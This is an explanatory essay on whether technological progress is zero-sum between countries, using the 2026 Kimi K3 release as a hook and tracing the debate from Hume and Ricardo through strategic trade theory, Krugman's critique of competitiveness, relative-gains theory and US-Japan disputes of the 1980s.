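# Whether innovation is zero-sum between nations, and what the answer means for AI policy

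## What the claim says, and the first answers to it, 1758 to 1958

A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other's loss. Economists have asked since the eighteenth century whether technical progress is zero-sum between countries, and they first debated it using the examples of wool, wine and cloth. The question has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), because many officials in Washington and Beijing treat the other country's progress as a loss to their own. That belief affects which computer chips American firms may sell to China, how the two governments fund research, and whether they can agree on common rules.

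The July 2026 release of Kimi K3, a language model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, shows how the question comes up. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Shen reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and trailed only the newest models from those two companies. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the usual estimate of China's lag had been six to eight months and that the gap was now nearer to weeks. Moonshot also promised to publish K3's weights, which would make it an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. American labs generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, as Krywko explains in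 *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026).

American share prices fell. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, blamed American regulation and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race" (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

Americans' losses are harder to identify. *Kimi K3 moment should prompt some to rethink AI's future* (2026), an editorial in China Daily, put K3's cost to users at roughly a third to a fifth of that of comparable American models, though China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper and had every reason to advertise the price. ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) also described Chinese models winning users in the United States because they are cheap and efficient. Shares in Nvidia, the American chip designer, dropped, although Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models*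 (2026) pointed out that running the full K3 requires several million dollars' worth of Nvidia's processors. The clear losers were OpenAI and Anthropic, which now had a cheaper competitor. Constantin's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (2026) reported that Wall Street considered the release bad for those two companies and good for everyone else.

White House officials also accused Moonshot of theft, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Trump under pressure from all sides over*. They said it had copied the abilities of Anthropic's strongest model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If so, some of Moonshot's gain was a loss to Anthropic. Dean Ball of OpenAI, though critical of open weights, thought distillation could not account for how good K3 was.

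### Four claims in one phrase

People who call such a contest zero-sum may mean any of four things:

1. The world total does not grow. Whatever China gains, others lose, down to the last dollar. Only this is zero-sum in the strict sense.
2. The rival's progress leaves the home country poorer or less safe than it was before. This is an absolute loss.
3. The rival's progress leaves the home country weaker compared with the rival, because the home country gains less. This is a relative loss.
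4. Whoever arrives first keeps nearly all the benefit or power, and later arrivals get little. This is winner takes all.

An example shows the difference between a zero-sum contest, an absolute loss and a relative loss. If two countries start at 100 each, and a new technology adds 2 to the home country and 4 to its rival, the total rises from 200 to 206, so the contest is positive-sum. The home country has suffered no absolute loss, because it now stands at 102. It has suffered a relative loss, because it was level with its rival and is now 2 behind.

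China's long boom may have followed this pattern. According to AEI's *The China Shock Revisited Again*, it reduced America's share of world output but still made Americans richer, because many goods became cheaper to buy and easier for American firms to produce.

The four claims also need different evidence. A relative loss is easy to show, since it follows whenever the rival grows faster, but it takes a further argument to show that the loss matters. A country has little reason to mind a rival's faster progress in vaccines but strong reason to mind it in armies, because an army's strength counts only against another army. An absolute loss has to appear in incomes or in safety. Winner takes all is a forecast about how long a lead lasts and what the leader can do with it, and it could come true even if the world total grows enormously. A speaker who has proved a relative loss still needs separate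 evidence that the world total is fixed.

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, offers an explanation for why people confuse competition between companies with competition between countries in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026). The American and Chinese firms that lead in AI face a nearly zero-sum contest, because each wants a bigger share of one market. People are tempted to see their home countries as being in the same contest, which Coyle thinks is misleading. For a country, AI is a general-purpose technology that most of the economy can use, like electricity. When a Chinese firm takes a customer from an American firm, the American firm loses, but the customer, who may well be American, gets a better or cheaper product.

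The K3 episode gives Coyle some support. Ball, whose job is to think about OpenAI's strategy, urged the US government to create "regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. Sacks replied that the leading closed labs wanted the government to get rid of their competition. Ball may well have had national security in mind, but a company asking for protection can use the same words as a security official giving a warning, and the government has to work out which it is hearing. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the Bennett School anthology that includes Coyle's essay, the war scholar Lawrence Freedman gives a related warning that domestic pressure can lock states into such contests as firmly as any real need.

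Company and country are harder to separate than Coyle's essay suggests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's profits go largely to American shareholders, employees and tax collectors, so a loss of profit is partly a national loss. Whether that loss outweighs the saving to American users depends on the size of each, which the arms-race metaphor doesn't help measure. Economists developed the tools to measure them long before computers existed, mostly while arguing over whether a country should fear its neighbours' industry.

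### Hume against the jealousy of trade

Mercantilism, the doctrine that guided European governments from about the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, supported the strict zero-sum belief. It measured a nation's strength by its stock of gold and silver. A country without mines could add to that stock only by selling more abroad than it bought. Since one country's trade surplus is another's deficit, the contest for bullion was zero-sum. Mercantilists mistook bullion for wealth. In 1752, the Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked the bullion theory, arguing that money flowing into a country raises its prices, so its goods sell less well abroad and the money flows out again.

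That left the broader fear that a neighbour's skill is itself a threat. Hume, in *Of the Jealousy of Trade* (1758), held that the growth of riches in one nation "commonly promotes the riches and commerce of all its neighbours". One reason was that a neighbour with no industry cannot buy, because it has nothing to give in exchange.

The other reason was imitation, which is more relevant to a dispute about technology. Hume wrote that British farming and manufacturing had been crude two centuries earlier, and that every improvement since had come from copying foreigners. At each step, he wrote, "The commodity is first imported from abroad, to our great discontent". People then learn to make it themselves, to everyone's visible advantage, yet they still complain that foreigners have any skills at all. The foreigners keep the skill after teaching it, which is why economists now call ideas nonrival.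 Hume added that a country's own skills would stagnate without new examples from abroad.

Hume also considered a hard case for his view, in which a neighbour learned to make woollen cloth, England's staple. He replied that a staple rests on some natural advantage, and a country that loses its staple despite that advantage should blame its own idleness or bad government. Richer neighbours also buy more cloth, so demand for English wool might hold up or even grow. If it shrank, the wool workers could turn to linen, silk or iron, and Hume thought a country was safer when it didn't depend on a single trade.

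The weak step in Hume's argument is the last one, that industry "may easily be diverted" from one branch to another. A forty-year-old weaver with a loom and a family may not have found it easy to change trades. Modern trade economists concede this point. Elwell (2007), in *Chinese Economic Growth*, a report for the US Congress, grants that trade harms some domestic industries and the workers whom imports displace, even though it raises national income. So the claim that "we" lose can be true of a town even when it is false of the country as a whole.

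Hume allowed one exception, for a people like the Dutch, who had little land and few goods of their own and lived as brokers and carriers for other nations. Such a people might reasonably fear that its neighbours would learn to manage their own affairs. Even then he expected the loss to take generations, because established capital and connections are hard to displace and because busier neighbours would at first give the brokers more to carry. He also observed that the Dutch had less political influence than before, which he attributed to their debts, while their commerce was as large as it had been a century earlier. They had lost relative power without any absolute loss of trade, though Hume did not draw that distinction explicitly.

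The essay ends with a prayer for the flourishing commerce of Germany, Spain, Italy "and even France itself", with which Britain was then at war. Hume considered only wealth and did not discuss what France might do with its share.

### Ricardo, Mill and the division of the gains

Hume had no arithmetic to show that a weak producer could trade with a strong one and come out ahead. David Ricardo supplied it in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In his example, England needs the work of 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth, and 120 men to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal is better at both, needing 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. If England trades its cloth for Portugal's wine, England gets the wine for the work of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets the cloth for the work of 80 men instead of 90.

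The saving arises because the two countries give up different amounts of one good to get the other. To make one more unit of wine, England must give up 1.2 units of cloth (120 divided by 100), and Portugal only about 0.89 (80 divided by 90). Economists say that Portugal has a comparative advantage in wine, meaning that it gives up less of other goods to make wine than England does. By the same ratios, England has a comparative advantage in cloth, although it is worse than Portugal at making it. A country can be worse at making everything and still have a comparative advantage in something, so a rival's being better at everything does not by itself shut the country out of trade.

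In Ricardo's example, any price between 0.89 and 1.2 units of cloth for a unit of wine benefits both countries. Near 1.2 Portugal takes almost the whole gain, and near 0.89 England does. John Stuart Mill explained in the 1840s that the price depends on how strongly each country demands the other's goods. If the English want wine badly and the Portuguese have only a mild interest in cloth, the price moves in Portugal's favour. Trade is still positive-sum, because it makes both countries richer than they would be without it, but with technology given, a better price for one is a worse price for the other.

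Economists track that price as the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. When the ratio falls, the country has to hand over more exports for the same imports. To a first approximation the effect on the country's real income is

$$\frac{\Delta y}{y} \approx m \times \frac{\Delta T}{T}$$

where $y$ is real income, $m$ is imports as a share of income and $T$ is the terms of trade.

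Suppose a country has an income of \$100 and spends \$14 of it on imports, and its terms of trade worsen by 5%. The same imports now cost about 70 cents more in exports, a loss of 0.7% of income (0.14 × 5%). This formula assumes that exports and imports roughly balance. The true loss is a little smaller, since buyers switch away from goods that have become more expensive. An economy that grows by 2% a year makes up 0.7% in about four months. When foreign competition worsens a large country's terms of trade, the loss is small relative to income because the country produces most of what it consumes. But if the terms of trade worsen every year, the loss recurs every year.

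Ricardo and Mill show that trading with a more capable country is better than not trading at all. But an American worried about China is usually asking whether the United States is worse off than it was before China improved. Both countries can gain from trade before and after the improvement, and one of them can still gain less after it than before.

### Hicks, Bhagwati and the direction of progress

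After the Second World War, Europeans were the ones who worried. European countries wanted more American goods than they could pay for with the dollars they earned, and many economists expected this "dollar shortage" to last. Charles Kindleberger predicted in a 1950 book that it would be permanent, as Dellas and Tavlas recount. Roy Harrod had called the allegation of a shortage "collective effrontery" in 1947.

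The economist Harry Johnson divided the explanations into two kinds. In the first, which was monetary, American wages rose more slowly than American productivity, so American prices fell and other countries had to either lower their own prices or devalue their currencies. The second came from John Hicks, who asked in his 1953 inaugural lecture at Oxford whether American productivity growth was making Europe poorer in real terms, regardless of exchange-rate policy.

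Hicks answered that the effect on Europe depends on which American industries improve. If America gets better at making the machinery it already exports, more machinery reaches the world market and Europeans can buy it for less. If America gets better at making goods it used to buy from Europe, it imports less, the price of those goods falls, and Europe must give more of its own output for each American machine. Devaluation would then balance Europe's accounts, but only by reducing European purchasing power, as people had feared. Hicks believed that American progress leaned strongly towards import substitutes.

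Hsieh and Ossa, in *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China* (2011), call it a classic proposition of their field that a country's productivity growth can either help or harm its trading partners. In older models, where trade rests on comparative advantage alone, this growth affects trading partners only through the terms of trade. Whether it helps or harms them depends on Hicks's distinction between growth in the goods a country exports and growth in the goods it imports. Vines later applied the model to Asia and a rich "North" in *Technical Progress, Global Imbalances and World Economic Recovery Without Inflation*. If Asia becomes more productive in the goods it exports, the North gets cheaper imports and has to adjust very little, but if Asia becomes more productive in the goods it imports, the North's wages and spending have to fall.

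A small model shows how both results arise. Xing and Zhang (2018), in *Population, Technological Progress and the Welfare of the North-South Trade*, follow Ricardo in modelling two countries and two goods. Their example is T-shirts and computers, and they have China and the United States in mind. The figures here are chosen for easy arithmetic. The South has four workers for every Northern worker, and everyone splits spending equally between the two goods. A Northern worker can make 2 shirts or 10 computers. A Southern worker can at first make 1 of either, so the South exports shirts and the North exports computers.

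| Output of a Southern worker | A Northern worker consumes | A Southern worker consumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 shirt or 1 computer (the start) | 2 shirts, 5 computers | 0.5 shirts, 1.25 computers |
| 2 shirts or 1 computer | 4 shirts, 5 computers | 1 shirt, 1.25 computers |
| 1 shirt or 2.5 computers | 2 shirts, 5 computers | 0.5 shirts, 1.25 computers |
| 1 shirt or 4 computers | 1.25 shirts, 5 computers | 0.5 shirts, 2 computers |

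When the South doubles its skill at making shirts, which it exports, Northerners get twice as many shirts for the same work. When the South improves at making computers, which it imports, nothing changes at first, because buying them from the North is still the better deal. Once a Southern worker can make 2.5 computers, a quarter of the Northern level, the South does equally well making its own. Each improvement after that leaves the North worse off. By the time a Southern worker can make 4 computers, a Northern worker has lost 0.75 of a shirt.

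The North's loss is absolute, but the contest is still not zero-sum, because the total grew. For each Northern worker who lost 0.75 of a shirt, four Southern workers together gained 3 computers, worth 1.2 shirts at the starting price. The North also remains better off than it would be without trade, when a Northern worker would have only 1 shirt. Northern workers fall to that level only if the South reaches 5 computers, where the two countries' ratios match and there is no longer a reason to trade. Paul Samuelson made this case famous in 2004.

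A larger South reaches the harmful range sooner, and Xing and Zhang suggest that this is why China's progress worries Americans more than Vietnam's does.

The North's own productivity growth can outweigh the damage. Once the South makes both goods, the North loses only if $\alpha b > a$, where $a$ is the growth rate of the North's computer productivity, $b$ is how much faster the South's productivity grows in computers than in shirts, and $\alpha$ is the share of spending that goes on shirts. In this model $\alpha$ is also the North's import share, and $b$ is the rate at which its terms of trade worsen, so the condition compares the loss from the earlier income formula with the North's own progress. For the North to lose, $b$ has to be more than twice $a$ if the import share is one half, and more than about seven times $a$ if it is 14%.

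The model has no new products, and its Northerners learn nothing from the South's engineers, so it excludes by assumption the benefit Hume stressed most. It is best read as proof that a rival's progress *can* cause an absolute loss, though only data can show how often it does.

After Hicks's lecture, it was America's terms of trade that worsened, by about 1% a year from their peak in the mid-1960s to about 1980. Imports were then about 10% of national income, so Elwell puts the loss at about 0.1% of income a year. He thinks the most likely cause was the recovery of the industrial economies wrecked by the war, which began competing again in the goods America exported. The oil price rises of 1973 and 1979 also made American imports more expensive, so the recovery cannot explain all of the decline. Hicks's mechanism still looks sound, but it worked in the opposite direction from the one he feared,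 and the yearly loss was much smaller than the growth in incomes.

In 1958 Jagdish Bhagwati took this logic to its extreme and showed that growth can make the growing country poorer. Johnson had made a similar argument in 1955. For example, a country might export only coffee and buy everything else abroad. If its harvest rises by 10% but foreigners want hardly more coffee than before, the price might fall by 15%, and the country's earnings would drop from 100 to 93.5. The country would be poorer despite producing more, and coffee drinkers abroad would benefit from the lower price.

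This happens only under unusual conditions. The country must be a large enough seller to move the world price, foreign demand must respond weakly to that price, and the growth must be mostly in the export good. Trade must also be a big part of the economy. Where imports are 14% of income, the terms of trade would have to worsen by more than 7% to cancel growth of 1%. A government that sees this coming can tax or limit exports to keep the price up. In this case a country's growth benefits its neighbours and harms the country itself, which is the opposite of what the jealousy of trade assumes.

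## The quarrel over Japan: strategic industries and relative gains, 1983 to 2000

Hicks had worried about what American progress would do to Europe. By the 1980s many Americans had the same worry about Japan. Japan overtook the United States as the world's largest carmaker in 1980. A year later, under pressure from Washington, it agreed to limit car exports to America to 1.68 million a year. Intel, an early leader in memory chips, stopped making them in 1985, and by 1988 Japanese firms had about half of world semiconductor sales. The Heritage Foundation's *A Cautious Green Light for the U.S.-Japan Fighter Deal* put America's yearly trade deficit with Japan at \$55 billion.

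Only a handful of firms made memory chips or airliners, whereas thousands of small producers had made the woollen cloth that Hume wrote about. The successful firms could earn rents, meaning profits above what a firm needs to stay in business. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) openly chose such industries for support. The same technologies went into weapons. In a 1989 report on Soviet military power, the Pentagon warned that "the greatest challenge to the US technology and industrial base" would come from America's own allies, according to *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends* (2024), a history of a dispute over a fighter jet.

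Washington acted on chips first. It accused Japanese firms of dumping (selling abroad below cost), and in 1986 the two governments signed a semiconductor agreement. Japan promised to keep its firms' export prices above set minimums, and a confidential side letter recorded the expectation that foreign firms would hold 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years. When Washington judged in 1987 that Japan was not complying, it put 100% tariffs on \$300 million of Japanese goods. That year, 14 American chip companies founded Sematech, a joint research venture. The Pentagon paid about half of Sematech's budget of roughly \$200 million a year.

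Foreign firms did reach 20% of the Japanese chip market at the end of 1992. The price floors worked less well. American computer makers paid more for chips, and Japanese producers kept much of the extra money. Samsung of South Korea, which had not agreed to the floors, expanded while prices were high.

### Moving profits from one country to another

Standard trade theory gave Washington no reason to subsidise chips in reply. Brander and Spencer (1984) pointed out in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* that, under perfect competition, a country should welcome the cheaper goods when another country subsidises its exports. Their own model assumes imperfect competition. One firm in each of two countries sells the same good to a third country at a price above cost. If one government announces a subsidy before the firms decide how much to make, its firm will make more and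 the other firm does best to make less, so some of the foreign firm's profit moves to the subsidising country. In *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, Spencer and Brander (1983) had already used the same reasoning to explain research subsidies.

*Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman 1987) presents the argument in a small table. In it, Boeing and Airbus can each build a 150-seat airliner, but the market has room for only one. Neither America nor Europe buys the plane, so each side's only stake is its firm's profit.

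| Who builds the plane | Boeing's profit | Airbus's profit | Airbus's profit with a subsidy of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Boeing alone | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Airbus alone | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that Boeing has a head start and can commit to building. Airbus would lose 5 if it followed, so it stays out, and Boeing earns 100. Now suppose that before Boeing has committed, European governments promise Airbus 10 if it builds. Airbus will earn 5 if Boeing builds too and 110 if Boeing stays out, so it builds either way. Boeing knows this and stays out rather than lose 5. Airbus collects 110, of which 10 came from European taxpayers. The subsidy leaves Europe 100 better off and America 100 worse off.

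The arithmetic is right, and between these two players the contest is strictly zero-sum, but the result depends on European officials knowing Boeing's costs and on Washington not retaliating. If Boeing is slightly more efficient than the officials think, and would earn 5 against Airbus instead of losing 5, it builds anyway. Airbus then gets its subsidy of 10 but loses 5 on the plane, leaving Europe 5 poorer. Even when everyone knows the numbers, if Washington matches the subsidy, both firms build and report a profit of 5, while each country loses 5 after counting the cost to taxpayers.

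Krugman listed further problems. A subsidised aircraft industry bids up the wages of engineers, which reduces any rents earned abroad by other exporters that need them. A government therefore has to understand every industry that competes for the same people. Where the market has room for four or five firms, new entrants compete the rents away, and the subsidy ends up making planes cheaper for foreign airlines. It is even uncertain whether a government should subsidise exports or tax them. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed that if two firms compete by setting prices rather than quantities, the government should tax exports, because the tax commits its own firm to a higher price and the rival raises its price too.

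The table also leaves out the buyers. Brander and Spencer included them, and a numerical version of their model shows how much they matter. Suppose each plane costs 40 to make and the price is 100 minus the total number of planes sold. The two exporting countries' columns give profit minus any subsidy, and the buyers' column gives what the planes are worth to them minus the price they pay.

| | Price | Home country | Rival country | Buyers in the third country | Total |
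|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 60 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Home country subsidises | 55 | 450 | 225 | 1,012.5 | 1,687.5 |
| Both subsidise | 52 | 288 | 288 | 1,152 | 1,728 |

With its best subsidy, the home country gains only 50 and the rival loses 175, but buyers gain 212.5. So even in the model that gave the zero-sum view its best economic argument, the contest is positive-sum when buyers are included. When both governments subsidise, both exporting countries end up well below the 400 they started with. Neither government wants to stop alone, because its country would then drop to 225. Brander and Spencer concluded that exporting countries would gain by agreeing not to subsidise, but that each would be tempted to cheat.

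Real industries fit parts of this. Richard Baldwin and Krugman simulated the contest over the 16K memory chip of the late 1970s and found that Japan's exporters could not have competed without their closed home market. They also found that the protection cost Japan more than it gained. *Industrial Policy and International Competition*, a study of wide-bodied jets, describes how costs fall as a firm builds more planes, so an early lead is valuable. But Airbus's subsidies didn't drive Boeing out. Both firms built planes with government help, and the dispute led to American tariffs in 2019 and European ones in 2020, which the two sides suspended in 2021. People still argue over whether Airbus was a success for its sponsors. American Compass, a think tank that favours industrial policy, has attacked the economist Adam Posen for using the Airbus case to argue against subsidies.

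A second argument for favouring chips was that firms do less research than the country needs, because other firms get some of the benefit by taking apart their products and hiring their staff. A government can reasonably pay for more. Whether this sets countries against each other depends, as Krugman noted, on how far the knowledge spreads. Where the research happens matters a great deal to America if the knowledge passes mainly by word of mouth among people who live near each other, as in Silicon Valley, but not if American chip firms can learn from Japanese research. Krugman wrote in 1987 that nobody knew whether a dollar of semiconductor research brought ten cents of outside benefit or ten dollars. Seven years later Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured learning in chip production and found that it spilled over between firms in different countries as much as between firms in the same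 one.

### Industries that a country can keep

Ralph Gomory, a mathematician who had directed research at IBM, and the economist William Baumol took the possibility of conflict further in *Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests* (2000). They studied what they called retainable industries, which need large scale or long experience. A newcomer to such an industry starts out small, with high costs, and cannot dislodge the incumbent, even if it could eventually do the work just as well. Which country has which industry therefore depends on history, and many ways of dividing the world's industries among countries are stable.

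The main result, as Sha and Hughes describe it in *New Thinking in International Trade*, is that in some zones both trading partners gain from a change, while in others one country advances at the other's expense. A simple example shows why. Two countries have 100 workers each, and the world buys ten goods, spending equally on each. Each worker can make one unit of a good, but only in an industry their country already has. The living standards below are averages across the ten goods, scaled so that a home country with all ten industries has a standard of 100.

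| Industries the rival has | Home living standard | Rival's living standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 125 | 14 |
| 2 | 132 | 33 |
| 3 | 129 | 55 |
| 4 | 118 | 78 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 78 | 118 |

When the rival has one industry, all its workers work in it for very low pay, and the home country buys that good at a ninth of the price of its own goods. If the rival gains a second industry, the home country has two cheap imports, although neither is as cheap as the first was. With each further industry, the home country loses more from rising wages abroad than it gains from another cheap import. The home country therefore does best when the rival has two of the ten industries and is poor but not destitute.

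When the rival has between two and five industries, its progress makes the home country worse off in absolute terms, though the combined total still grows. Gomory and Baumol therefore advised a developed country to welcome progress in much poorer countries and to compete hard against countries near its own level, as Japan was near America's in the 1980s.

Gomory and Baumol both spoke at a 2006 conference on global competition and comparative advantage. Some participants accepted their theory but doubted that any real pair of countries was in the zone of conflict, while others thought the United States was already there and losing. Memory chips are hard for the theory to explain. Making them takes huge factories and long experience, so a country that leads in them should find the lead easy to keep. Yet America lost its lead to Japan in the early 1980s, and Japan lost it to South Korea in the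 1990s. The number of industries did not stay fixed either. Intel left memory for microprocessors and became far larger.

### Krugman's attack on competitiveness

By the early 1990s, the idea that nations compete as companies do had moved from academic models to bestsellers and presidential speeches. Lester Thurow, an economist at MIT, argued in *Head to Head* (1992) that America, Japan and Europe would compete for the same few industries and that some would lose. Krugman, whose own work had helped make strategic trade policy respectable, answered in *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (1994).

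Krugman's case rested on how small trade was relative to the American economy. Exports were only about a tenth of output. A country does not close, as a company does, when it cannot pay its suppliers, but foreign competition can reduce its purchasing power by worsening its terms of trade. Krugman measured that loss. From 1959 to 1973, American output per hour of work grew by 1.85% a year, and the purchasing power of that output, which takes import prices into account, grew by 1.87%. From 1973 to 1990 the two rates were 0.73% and 0.65%. Slower growth in America's own productivity accounted for 91% of the slowdown in purchasing power. Worsening terms of trade reduced annual growth by only about 0.08 percentage points in the later period.

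Krugman also checked whether the favoured industries were as valuable as their supporters believed. Many supporters wanted America to move into industries with high value added per worker, which they took to mean high technology. In 1988, value added per worker was \$488,000 in cigarettes, \$283,000 in oil refining and \$64,000 in electronics. It is high mostly in industries that use a lot of machinery per worker or have a lot of market power. Krugman feared that governments preoccupied with competitiveness would waste money on the wrong industries and start trade wars.

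Thurow, Clyde Prestowitz and others replied in *Foreign Affairs* two issues later. Thurow accepted that a country's standard of living is determined mostly at home. But he argued that foreign rivals force domestic firms to improve and give them something to copy, so competition has a larger effect than the share of exports suggests. Hume would have agreed, though he thought this was a reason to welcome the rivals. Prestowitz, a former US trade negotiator with Japan, distinguished between two kinds of trade. America can sell aircraft to Costa Rica and buy bananas without anyone losing a sale, but when Boeing and Airbus compete for a Saudi airline's order, one of them will lose it.

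Prestowitz was right about the aircraft order, but whether the country loses when Boeing loses an order depends on what the workers and capital would otherwise produce. Only the rent is lost permanently, plus whatever the workers suffer while they look for new jobs. Thurow's argument is harder to answer with Krugman's figures, because they measure how fast productivity grew but don't explain why. If losing the electronics industry had slowed learning across the economy, the damage would appear in the 91% that Krugman labelled domestic. Neither side showed how large that effect was.

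Krugman later separated the "Strategists", who had real models of rents and knowledge, from the "Mercantilists", who thought of trade as war. He wrote that a Mercantilist uses Strategic ideas "as a drunk uses a lamppost", for support rather than light. He conceded, though, that governments had opened up world trade mostly through an enlightened kind of mercantilism rather than because they understood the economists' case.

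### When the gap itself is the danger

Krugman focused on income, but the political scientists Michael Borrus and John Zysman were concerned with power. In *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security* (1991), they warned that America's relative decline and failing technological leadership would "soon undermine the exercise of American power". On this view, a relative loss can be dangerous even without an absolute one.

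Joseph Grieco had set out the theory behind this in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Grieco was a realist, one of a school of thinkers who start from the fact that no world government protects states from each other. A state in that position, Grieco argued, wants above all to stop others from gaining on it, because it cannot be sure what they will do with their strength. It may turn down a profitable deal if the partner profits more. Grieco put this in a formula:

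$$U = V - k(W - V)$$

Here $U$ is how much the state values the deal, $V$ is its own gain, $W$ is the partner's gain and $k$ is the weight it puts on the gap. Suppose the state gains 3 and the partner gains 5, so $U = 3 - 2k$. If $k = 0$, the state ignores the gap and values the deal at 3. If $k = 1$, it values the deal at 1 and still accepts. It refuses once $k$ exceeds 1.5.

The formula also shows how a positive-sum deal can come to look zero-sum. If both states have a $k$ of 10, the first values the deal at −17 and the second at 25. The two states still gain 8 in total, but both governments now judge the deal almost entirely by the gap between their gains, which is one side's advantage and the other's disadvantage.

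Grieco thought $k$ was always above zero, even between allies, and larger between enemies. Nobody can measure it, so it is easy to fit the formula to any decision after the fact. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found two more problems. Grieco wrote as though a state would refuse whenever its partner gained more, but his own formula allows a lot of cooperation. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and $k$ is 0.7, the state values the deal at 0.5 and accepts it. Grieco also neglected what happens if the state refuses. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more.

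That second objection matters for technology because a rival can often go to another supplier or do the work itself if one supplier refuses. Suppose the partner in the earlier example would gain 4 without the deal. Refusing would then leave the first state with nothing and 4 behind its partner, while accepting would give it 3 and leave it 2 behind. It should accept however much it cares about relative gains.

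Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the case for refusing unequal deals depends on the number of states. With only two, a state that refuses such a deal doesn't fall behind. But suppose there are ten, and each pair can make a deal worth 4 to each side, except that one state always gets 3 while its partners get 5. If that state accepts all nine deals, it has 27 and each of the others has 37, so it is 10 behind. If it refuses them all, it has nothing and the others have 32 each from dealing among themselves, so it is 32 behind. A state that cares about its relative position should therefore cooperate. Snidal's argument is weakest when two states are much stronger than the rest, because each then has only one serious rival.

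Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern with relative gains to the constraints states face rather than to their preferences. States in his model care only about their own gains, but they worry about a gap when the partner could use it against them, which depends on whether force is a real option. Suppose a state gains 3 from a deal and its partner gains 5. If the extra strength would let the partner attack later and seize 4, the first state ends up with −1 and should refuse. If a war would cost the partner more than it could seize, the partner has no reason to attack and the first state can safely take its 3. So $k$ depends on weapons, geography and the cost of war. This makes the argument easier to test than Grieco's version, because researchers can ask how a particular technology would change the outcome of a war.

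*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post that draws on Powell and R. Harrison Wagner, goes further and argues that all gains are relative, since anything worth fighting over can be divided and a bigger share for one side is a smaller share for the other. That is true when the total is fixed, but trade and innovation also change the total.

### Relative gains and an ally

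Michael Mastanduno tested the theory in 1991 on three American disputes with Japan, over a fighter jet, satellites and high-definition television. He found that officials worried about relative gains in all three but acted firmly only in the first two. Washington pressed Japan to open government purchases of satellites to foreign firms, and Japan agreed in 1990. The first Bush administration declined to adopt an industrial policy for high-definition television. Mastanduno attributed this to the officials in charge of economic policy, who believed in free markets and had the power to block intervention.

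The television case is a check on these fears. Crane compared the new technology to a food chain on which many other electronics industries depended, and warned that the wrong choice could harm the economy and national security. Beltz, of the American Enterprise Institute, cited the Japanese and European programmes as examples of how badly governments plan consumer technology. Events favoured Beltz, because Japan had spent decades on a largely analogue system that became obsolete when an American company, General Instrument, proposed a fully digital one in 1990.

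The fighter, the FSX, caused the most bitter quarrel. Japan had first wanted to develop the plane without American help, partly because MITI hoped Japanese engineers would learn skills they could use on airliners. Washington pushed hard for joint development, and the two governments reached a deal in November 1988. According to *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends*, Japan would pay the whole \$1.2 billion development cost and base the plane on the American F-16, and American firms would get 40% of the development work and 35 to 45% of production. American firms would also get access to Japanese work on composite wings and advanced radar, areas where some experts thought the Americans had much to learn.

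In absolute terms this was a good deal for America, but its opponents were concerned with relative gains. Senator John Heinz called it a "fire sale", in which Japan would get for \$500 million what had cost General Dynamics over \$7 billion. The Commerce Department feared that Japan would use the knowledge to compete with Boeing. The Defense and State Departments replied that the alliance with Japan mattered more. In 1989 the new Bush administration reopened the agreement. The final version restricted what the Americans could teach Japan, using elaborate export controls of the kind Washington had built for use against the Soviet bloc.

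Without the deal, Japan would have built the fighter alone, with the learning MITI wanted and no American share in the work. Even a state with a high $k$ should accept the deal in that case. Heinz's complaint would have had some force if the alternative had been no Japanese fighter.

In 1982 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, predicted that Japan "can and eventually will become a serious competitor" in civil aircraft. No Japanese competitor to Boeing ever appeared, and Mitsubishi abandoned its regional jet in 2023 without delivering any. The controls may have contributed to that, though Japan had also failed at airliners in the 1960s and 1970s, when American firms were teaching it much more freely.

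The broader fear faded too. Japanese stock and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and a decade of slow growth followed. America regained the lead in semiconductor sales in 1993, and Japan's share eventually fell to about a tenth. In dollars, Japan's economy fell from over two-thirds the size of America's in 1995 to under half in 2000, partly because the yen weakened. American productivity growth sped up after 1995, as the strict zero-sum claim would predict, but economists trace much of the increase to making and using computers, which contained cheap Asian memory chips. The forecasters of the early 1990s had also been wrong about Europe, which Thurow had expected to come out ahead.

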